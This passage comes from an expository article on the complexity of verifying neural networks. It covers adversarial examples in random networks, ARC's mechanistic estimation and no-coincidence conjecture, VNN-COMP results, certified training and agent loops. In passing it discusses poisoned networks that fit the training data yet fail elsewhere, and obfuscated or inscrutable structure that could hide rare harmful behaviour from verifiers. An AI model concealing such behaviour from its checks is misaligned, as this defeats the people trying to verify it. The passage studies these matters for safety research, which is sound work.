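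*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete. It also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving that the output stays below a threshold is hard for every threshold and every input region that has an interior, however small. The difficulty comes from the neurons that switch on and off, since *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that linear programming is enough for a network without them.

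*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) mentions that verification can be PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than any problem in NP, when a network uses rounded numbers, as real hardware does. For some networks that take graphs as input, verification is undecidable.

All of these are worst-case results. A network that encodes a difficult formula has carefully chosen weights, and a random draw is very unlikely to produce them.

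### Almost every random network can be fooled

An *adversarial example* is an input that differs only slightly from a given one but is classified differently. Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and one output, and classifies each input by the sign of its output. Even a random linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ has adversarial examples. Let $x$ have length $\sqrt{d}$ and let $w$ have length 1 and a random direction. In high dimensions $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $x$, so $|f(x)|$ is typically about 1. Moving $x$ along the line of $w$ by slightly more than $|f(x)|$ flips the sign. The change has a length of about 1, which is $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of $x$, or about 0.26% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels ($d = 150{,}528$).

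Between 2020 and 2022, four papers proved that random networks behave similarly. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$, with probability approaching one as $d$ grows, a path of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, leads to an input whose output has the opposite sign. The path follows the *gradient*, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The output at $x$ is small, at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ if $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, while the slope along the path stays above a fixed positive number. The slope stays that large because a random matrix that maps many dimensions to few still reaches every direction after the inactive neurons are removed.

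Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allowed the hidden layer to be wider than the input, though not exponentially wide. They showed that one straight step is enough to find an adversarial example. For smooth alternatives to ReLU, the gradient has a length of about 1 and changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for each unit of distance, so the network is nearly linear over a step of a few units and the calculation for $w \cdot x$ applies. ReLU needs a separate argument because its slope jumps at zero. In ReLU networks, a single direction works for most inputs, so the step doesn't have to follow the gradient at $x$.

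*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The change is again proportional to $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, but the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of $d$, the network computes nearly the same output for every input, so no input gets the opposite verdict.

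The remaining upper limit on width left open whether extremely wide networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit and allowed almost any activation function in place of ReLU. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around $x$. This is hard because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. However, the pattern of active neurons at $x$ depends on the first weight matrix $W$ only through the product $Wx$. Once $Wx$ is fixed, the part of $W$ that acts at right angles to $x$ is still random, and we can treat it as freshly drawn. Montanari and Wu also cite a proof of non-robustness for some trained two-layer networks, but Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training generally preserves near-linearity.

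These theorems give a partial decider for robustness. It computes the gradient at $x$, takes one step along it and runs the network again. If the sign has flipped, it outputs "not robust" and gives the new input as proof; otherwise it gives no answer. The decider is never wrong and takes little more computation than a few runs of the network. It answers for almost every random network the theorems cover, as long as the permitted change is somewhat larger than $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. If the permitted change is much smaller, the near-linearity that Bubeck and colleagues prove implies that the sign rarely changes within the permitted range. An algorithm could then always answer "robust" and seldom be wrong, but it would not prove that any particular network is robust.

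Exact verification is thus NP-hard, but for almost every random network, a single gradient step is enough to show that the network isn't robust. As with the Turing machines that fall off their tape, the question is easy because typical instances do so little. An untrained network's outputs don't mean anything, so nobody needs them to be robust.

### Estimating the average output without sampling

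One can also ask what a network outputs on average, which is usually estimated by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and events that occur once in a billion runs will almost certainly not appear. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, want to estimate the probability of such events from the network's weights. They call a method *mechanistic* if it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

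The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a problem's structure can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a small probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million tests in total, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Sampling whole outcomes would take about $10^{18}$ tests.

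*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that beats sampling for random networks. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for a feedforward network. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

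With a single hidden layer, the answer is exact and takes one line. If a neuron has weights $w$, then $w \cdot x$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\|w\|$, and the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ is $\|w\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying each neuron's average by its output weight and adding up the results gives the network's average output. In later layers, the input to each neuron is a sum of many weakly dependent numbers, so it is only approximately normal. The algorithm therefore also tracks corrections, using statistics called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $K$:

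1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the new sums from the old cumulants. This step adds no error.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function by a polynomial that fits it well for normally distributed inputs, and keep only the largest terms in the formula for the new cumulants.
4. At the output, return the mean.

The algorithm fails in this plain form because cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at width $n$, but the variance of a single neuron stays about the same size. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the cumulants with repeated neurons more carefully. When they tested the algorithm without this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width.

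With the corrections, the mean squared error shrinks at a rate of about $1/n^K$. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total, a factor of $n$ fewer than sampling. They assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a target error $\varepsilon^2$ of at most about $1/n^2$.

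They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers and $K = 4$, they did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that they would beat sampling again at a larger width.

The algorithm also outperforms sampling on rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a threshold, using as much compute as 5,695 samples would require. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually have found no such event.

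These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current software, minor operations take up most of the running time, so the advantage in seconds is smaller. It is also not known whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep or narrow random networks. The Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

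A more basic difference between the two methods is which networks their error guarantees cover. For any network, the expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. The bound for cumulant propagation applies only to the average error over random weights, so it doesn't limit the error on a particular network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that cumulant propagation would not work well throughout training, because it treats the weights as random.

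### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center hopes to handle networks that are not random by also giving its estimators an explanation of whatever structure makes a network unusual. This assumes that such explanations exist. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns the assumption into a mathematical conjecture. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were threes, we would expect someone to find out why.

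The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which are built from small gates that never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit $C$ turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has the property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros leads to an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If $C$ behaved like a random function, each of their outputs would end in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that none does is about

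$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. For large $n$, the formula underestimates the probability. At $n = 20$, it gives about $10^{-455{,}000}$, but there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ ways to draw a circuit with 400 layers of 20 gates, the depth that the Alignment Research Center suggests. At least one of these circuits has the property because it flips every bit, so the true probability is above $10^{-70{,}000}$. The property is still extremely rare. Jacob Hilton, one of the center's researchers, has written that they would have to abandon the conjecture if it weren't.

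According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$ that receives a circuit together with a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has the property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The advice plays the role of the explanation. For the circuit that flips every bit, it could simply point this out.

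Recognising $P$ is trivial by the standard of earlier sections, because an algorithm that answers "no" to every circuit is wrong only on a negligible set. The conjecture is about that set, since $V$ must accept every circuit in it. All the solvable instances of the Post correspondence problem likewise lay in the small remainder that the prefix test couldn't decide. A verifier for the conjecture would have to work on all of such a remainder, though the advice would help.

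The second condition allows some mistakes because a perfect verifier probably doesn't exist. Deciding $P$ is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Any formula can be turned into a circuit whose input consists of three blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each. The circuit flips all the bits of $z$ if $x$ doesn't satisfy the formula, and otherwise changes nothing. An input ending in $n$ zeros then leads to an output ending in $n$ zeros exactly when $x$ satisfies the formula. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

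Another reason for the allowance is that some circuits without $P$ closely resemble circuits with it. A circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Its only visible structure is the unchanged block. Since $V$ must accept all such circuits that have $P$, it will probably accept the others too.

An earlier version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits and the property of outputting 1 on every input. It failed because a verifier could try some random inputs, and because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. Sampling doesn't help in the current version because, for a typical circuit, a random input ending in $n$ zeros violates $P$ with probability only $2^{-n}$, so polynomially many trials will almost never find a violation.

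### A version for neural networks

Extending the conjecture to neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, and random ReLU networks do not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, calculate how the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs changes from layer to layer. In a very wide ReLU network, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, rising towards 1 with further layers. This fits the finding of Bartlett and colleagues that very deep random ReLU networks are nearly constant. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation falls towards 0 with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function tanh meets this condition,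 and so does ReLU after subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

The paper proposes a conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. The supposedly rare property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output with all entries negative. As worded, this property does not seem rare. Each output is all negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so if the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that none of the $2^n$ is all negative is again about 37%. No verifier could accept every network with the property and still reject 99% of random ones. The paper does not discuss this problem, but it is easy to fix. If only the first half of the output entries have to be negative, the expected number of inputs that give such an output rises from 1 to $2^{n/2}$, and having none becomes extremely unlikely.

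Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They argue that a proof would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure in a network. A refutation would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models.

### Objections and present status

Some researchers doubt the general principle. The blogger awestover discusses early versions in *refuting NCP* and expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. Even its proponents think that some circuit might have the property $P$ by chance, however implausible that is. They expect that nobody can rule this out, so they think the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

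Refuting the conjecture would also be hard. If NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true provided that the property $P$ is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and so that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

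The conjecture covers only whether suitable advice exists, not how to find it, and this is the more pressing difficulty for anyone checking a real network. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe *obfuscation* is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its text than from its inputs and outputs. An obfuscated circuit need not be a counterexample, because the advice could consist of the original program and the random choices used to disguise it. But nobody could work out that advice from the finished circuit. The center therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms in the weights. The same overview acknowledges that the center's researchers don't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

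## Trained neural networks: in what sense are they typical?

The theorems about random networks hold for almost every draw of the weights, but the networks people use have been through training. Whether such a theorem applies to a trained network depends on the population we compare the network with. There are three natural reference distributions:

- the random weights that training starts from;
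- random weights that happen to fit the training data;
- the networks that result from repeating the same training recipe with different random choices.

Most of the known theorems concern the starting weights. A trained network belongs to the population of networks that repeated training runs would produce, but mathematicians have proved very little about that population.

### Drawing a trained network by chance

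An untrained language model gives nearly the same probability to every possible next word, so a trained one differs from almost all random ones in the behaviour people care about. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance that randomly drawn weights land in a region around the trained weights where the network behaves in nearly the same way. They call this chance the *local volume*. They use a region rather than the exact trained weights because many slightly different weights give almost the same model.

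1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction.
2. Move in that direction until the network's predictions differ too much from the original ones. The usual limit is a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, which means that text drawn from the original model is on average about 1% less probable per token under the changed model.
3. Add up the probability along this line, using the distribution from which the initial weights came.
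4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

The averaging is the hard part. Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about 31 million weights, so volume grows with the 31-millionth power of distance. A direction that allows 1% more movement than another adds about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much volume. The average therefore depends on rare directions that a sample will probably miss, so the estimate is almost always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often from directions in which the network is less sensitive, then correcting for that bias. They find these directions using a record of past gradients that the training software already keeps.

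For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. The exact limit in step 2 matters little. Loosening it a hundredfold, to 1 nat, would remove only about 31 million of the zeros.

The true probability may still be much higher. The estimate amounts to nearly 12 decimal digits for each weight, but ordinary 32-bit storage keeps only about seven, and rounding to that precision hardly changes what a network does. If the trained weights were of the usual initial size, seven or eight digits per weight should be enough. The extra digits must come either from underestimating the probability or from trained weights well outside the usual range of random initialisation. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

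A tiny probability doesn't by itself make a network unusual, since any particular result of a million coin tosses is also improbable. The change during training is more informative. For Pythia, the local volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, so training moved the model into ever smaller regions of similar behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the number of zeros after the decimal point in the probability as a measure of how much information the network contains, which should grow as it learns.

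### What still looks random in the weights

Individual weight matrices can look random even when the whole network is not. Random-matrix theory predicts how strongly a matrix of pure noise stretches different directions. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let $X$ be a large matrix with $n$ rows and $p$ columns whose entries are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c = p/n$. The eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$, which are the squares of the stretching factors divided by $n$, then lie between

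$$\sigma^2(1-\sqrt{c})^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{c})^2.$$

With 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this range runs from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $2.25\sigma^2$.

Trained matrices typically have a *bulk* of eigenvalues that roughly follows the law, and some much larger eigenvalues outside it. According to *SETOL* (2025), a matrix with only a few correlations has a few large eigenvalues, and the bulk keeps its shape. *Diffract* (2026) describes a stronger departure in well-trained models, where the number of large eigenvalues falls off slowly with their size $\lambda$, as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1.5 and 5. Better models tend to have smaller $\alpha$. The boundary between the bulk and the large eigenvalues is not sharp. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) separates them at the upper end of the random range, but calls this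 threshold approximate because trained weights are not random Gaussian numbers.

The bulk may still contain learned patterns, because a pattern hidden in noise produces an outlier only if it is strong enough. In the example with 4,000 rows, the variance in the pattern's direction must exceed $1.5\sigma^2$, and a weaker pattern stays inside the bulk. Whether a matrix looks random also depends on the test. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) examined two kinds of attention matrix during fine-tuning. Parts of them could look as random as possible, as measured by a form of entropy, yet their eigenvalues still departed from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

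Tests on single matrices also miss any relation between layers. Suppose we draw one random matrix and copy it into two layers of a network. Each layer on its own would pass every test of randomness, but the two layers are identical, and the theorems about random networks assume that layers are independent.

### Random networks that fit the data

Training fits a network to data, so a fairer comparison might be with random networks that also fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose describe a 2022 experiment of this kind by Chiang and co-authors. The experiment used an algorithm called Guess & Check, which keeps drawing random weights until the training error falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which lowers the error in many small steps.

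Drawing random networks until one fits the labels soon becomes impractical. If a random network's answers were like coin tosses, it would take about a thousand draws to match ten yes-or-no labels and about a billion to match thirty. For larger tasks, researchers have to estimate the probabilities indirectly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used an approximation for very wide networks and found promising agreement with gradient descent, but also some signs that the two can differ.

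*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimated two probabilities for functions $f$ that make no errors on the training set $S$, using several standard networks and datasets. $P_B(f \mid S)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$, and $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that training by gradient descent ends at $f$. Among functions that fit the data equally well, $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Simple functions, a tiny fraction of the total, had most of the probability, and gradient descent mostly found the same ones. The choice of training algorithm made a smaller difference.

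Simple functions are common among random networks because a function that depends on few weights leaves the others free. This resembles cloning, where the unused rows of a Turing machine can contain anything. A function that requires precise values for all its weights occurs in a much smaller share of random draws. Scherlis and Belrose found an extreme case of free weights in a network that reads handwritten digits. Some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images. The bias toward simple functions is similar to that of the universal distribution, which gives simple strings more weight, but it comes from the network's architecture and doesn't have to be imposed.

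Scherlis and Belrose doubt that gradient descent samples exactly from the networks that fit the data. For a simple bowl-shaped error surface, they calculate that gradient descent narrows the range of weights exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so the weights it reaches don't have the spread that exact sampling would give. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that when there are separate low-error regions, the probability of training ending in one is roughly proportional to its volume, however the weights are distributed within it.

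They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they trained to fit the same data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training favours large regions, although it doesn't establish how large a role volume plays. The poisoned network's existence matters more for verification, because it shows that networks that fit the same training data can behave very differently on other inputs, and a user can't tell from a good fit which kind they have.

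### Repeating the same recipe

When engineers train a network, a random *seed* determines its initial weights and the order of the training data. The training procedure therefore defines a distribution over networks, and training again with a different seed draws another sample from it. This is the only distribution we can be certain the original network came from, and anyone who can afford more training runs can sample from it.

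How much the draws differ depends on what one measures. Different draws of the same language model usually get very similar average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Training followed a highly consistent course across seeds, with a few outlier runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe with different seeds scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. Their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, and the seed determined whether an extra training step seemed to help or hurt.

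Models trained with different random seeds can have similar average accuracy but give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two seeds that both reach 60% accuracy but give the same prediction on only 20% of the examples. That is the smallest possible overlap, because two models that are each right on 60% of the examples must both be right on at least 20%. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models that differed only in their seed generalised differently to inputs unlike the training data.

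Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds over the course of training. At first, all the models give every token nearly equal probability. They then quickly become more alike, quickly diverge, and slowly become more alike again. This last stage is faster in larger models and never happens in the smallest. The models agree more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

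This pattern suggests that a training recipe determines common behaviour more firmly than rare behaviour. If so, ordinary testing would already find most of the properties that almost all runs share. Rare failures are harder to predict from other runs, and they are often why people want a proof.

### What verifiers can prove about a particular network

One can try to prove properties of a particular network without asking whether it is typical. Most of the best tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) use the same basic method. Given a range of allowed inputs to the network, the tool calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input, $z$. If the upper bound is negative, the neuron is always off, and if the lower bound is positive, it is always on. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, and the tool encloses its output between straight lines. For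 example, if $z$ lies between −1 and 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at least 0 and at most $\frac{3}{4}(z+1)$.

The tool uses these bounds to calculate a range for the network's output. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the tool picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. Every split can double the number of cases, so the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons. Meanwhile, the tool searches for a counterexample.

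Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the instances in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). Nearly a third of these instances came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, and without that set the share is 91%. The table shows some of the winner's results by network size.

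| Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Images, CORA set | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84.4% |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
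| Image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
| Images, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The image-classifying transformers are among the smallest networks in the table but have the lowest share, partly because their attention layers use more complicated functions than ReLU. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but in some of its 18 instances only a single pixel can change. A network even smaller than the transformers, with 275 weights, controls a simulated drone. The two best tools settled all 80 of its instances, while the third-placed tool settled only eight.

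The tools also settle instances designed to be hard. One set encodes random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much like the construction that proves verification NP-hard. Four tools settled all 100 instances in the set. These formulas are small for modern solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but NP-hardness alone evidently doesn't prevent verification at this scale.

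As in the software competition, the percentages describe a hand-picked population. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a simple method could already verify, which lowers the share solved. The scoring can raise it, because a tool that reports that a property holds gets full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, although the winner could prove only 123. The transformer set excludes most images for which an attack succeeds, so a wrong answer would have been hard to expose. ACT gave ten incorrect answers in other sets.

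Even the winner gave one wrong answer in the main track. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 instances, gave none. Its developers produced it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Rounding is another source of doubt, because the proofs usually assume exact numbers and real hardware rounds them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another.

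### Training a network to make proofs easier

Developers can also choose a training method that makes the network easier to verify. In *certified training*, the algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output over a small range around each training image, and adjusts the weights so that both the output and the bounds give the right answer. This favours networks for which these rough bounds are enough to verify them.

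One set in the 2026 competition comes from six networks trained in this way. For each network, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, for up to 1,000 seconds each, to check whether the network classifies the image correctly however its colour values change within a fixed limit. A limit of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps on a scale of 255.

| Data and limit | Network | Accuracy | Proven accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
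|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The networks trained for the larger limit on CIFAR-10 leave far fewer cases unsettled, but they misclassify over 40% of the unchanged images, while ordinary networks misclassify fewer than 10%. In every pair, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but at the 2/255 limit it also had more than twice the share of cases that ran out of time.

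These figures don't directly compare certified training with ordinary training. The CORA set is suited to that comparison because it contains one architecture trained in an ordinary way and in two ways meant to ease verification. But the competition's scores combine all three, so they don't show how much time each method saves.

A tool called Relusplitter changes the difficulty of verification without changing what the network computes. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable. For example, suppose the input $z$ to a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so its output is just $z$. But we can also write

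$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z),$$

which replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. The new network is a clone of the old one, and a verifier may need many more cases to reach the same verdict. The two best tools of 2026 still settled all 120 instances in the Relusplitter set. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits neurons into cases, settled 43%.

How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on both the function it computes and how its weights represent that function. Two training runs could produce models that give the same answers but take very different amounts of time to verify.

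### The distance to large language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many. GPT-3 is a transformer, and the competition's transformers for classifying images have at most 76,000 weights. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Some of the competition's image generators also contain transformers and are larger, but only five of their inputs can vary.

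The properties are also limited. In nearly all the image tasks, the property is that small changes to a given picture don't change its classification. For a chatbot, one would want to prove, for example, that it never helps a user commit fraud, but nobody knows how to write that as a set of inequalities on numbers.

The sentence classifiers are an example of a partial solution. The designers wanted to prove that a filter recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. They rephrased each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier then proved or disproved that a classifier with 4,000 weights gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but another wording of the same question may fall outside the box. The language model that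 produces the numbers also remains unverified.

### A model that acts in a loop

All these proofs concern a single pass through fixed weights, but a chatbot makes many passes. After each one, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that means "stop" or the text reaches a length limit.

Such a loop can run forever without a limit, but the model can take only a fixed amount of text into account. With 50,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are about $10^{470{,}000}$ possible texts. If the model always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest text when it runs out of room, it must either stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, though the worst case would take too long to run in practice.

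An *agent* is a model that can call tools. It can write to a file, run a program, read the result and continue. If its storage can grow without limit, the model can serve as a Turing machine's instruction table, supplying one instruction on each pass. A few dozen instructions are enough for a Turing machine that can simulate every other, so the system can run any program without changes to the model's weights. Each pass ends, but no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the sequence of passes ends. In practice, storage is finite and operators set time limits.

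The agent's behaviour also depends on things that training didn't determine, such as the web pages it reads and the programs it runs. An instance now consists of the weights, the instructions, the tools and everything the tools might return. A theorem about random weights covers only the weights.

A proof about a single pass can still cover an endless loop if it applies to every situation the loop can reach. In one of the competition's sets, the networks combine a controller with a model of the system it controls, whose state consists of two to six numbers. The task is to prove that from every state in a safe set, the next state is also in the set. If so, a system that starts in the set stays there forever, by the same reasoning as in the window method for Turing machines. The best tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The proofs rely on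 a known model of how the system responds to each action, which an agent on the open internet doesn't have.

### When a theorem about random networks carries over

Certified training produces networks that lack a property almost all random networks have. The theorems on adversarial examples imply that a small change to the input fools nearly every random network they cover, because such networks are almost linear near a given input. We can calculate the effect for a random linear classifier with two classes and a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 colour values. If a typical value is about half the maximum, changing each value by 8/255 of the maximum in the worst direction flips the classification for about 99% of classifiers. Yet the standard network trained for that limit provably classifies 35.5% of the test images correctly under any change within the limit.

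This is possible because a theorem about almost all networks allows exceptions, and training can lead straight to them. Let $E$ be the set of exceptions to some theorem about random weights, and let $F$ be the set of networks that behave as training requires. Even if training were a perfectly fair draw from $F$, we would know only that

$$P(E \mid F) \leq \frac{P(E)}{P(F)}.$$

The theorem carries over if exceptions are much rarer than the required behaviour. If the theorem fails with a probability of only $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the required behaviour is as rare as estimated for Pythia 31M, the right-hand side is $10^{359{,}000{,}000}$, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Every network that behaves like Pythia could then be an exception. Rybalov's proof about cloning depends on a similar comparison between the share of programs that a decider leaves undecided and the share that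 are clones.

The inequality is more useful when the selection is mild. Suppose that a dangerous flaw appears in one of every 1,000 runs of a training recipe. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one that does best on tests, at most 1% of models released this way have the flaw, even if flawed models tend to do better on the tests. But applying this bound requires knowing how often the recipe produces the flaw. Ten runs without it would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 26%.

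## Arguments that undecidability makes AI impossible to verify

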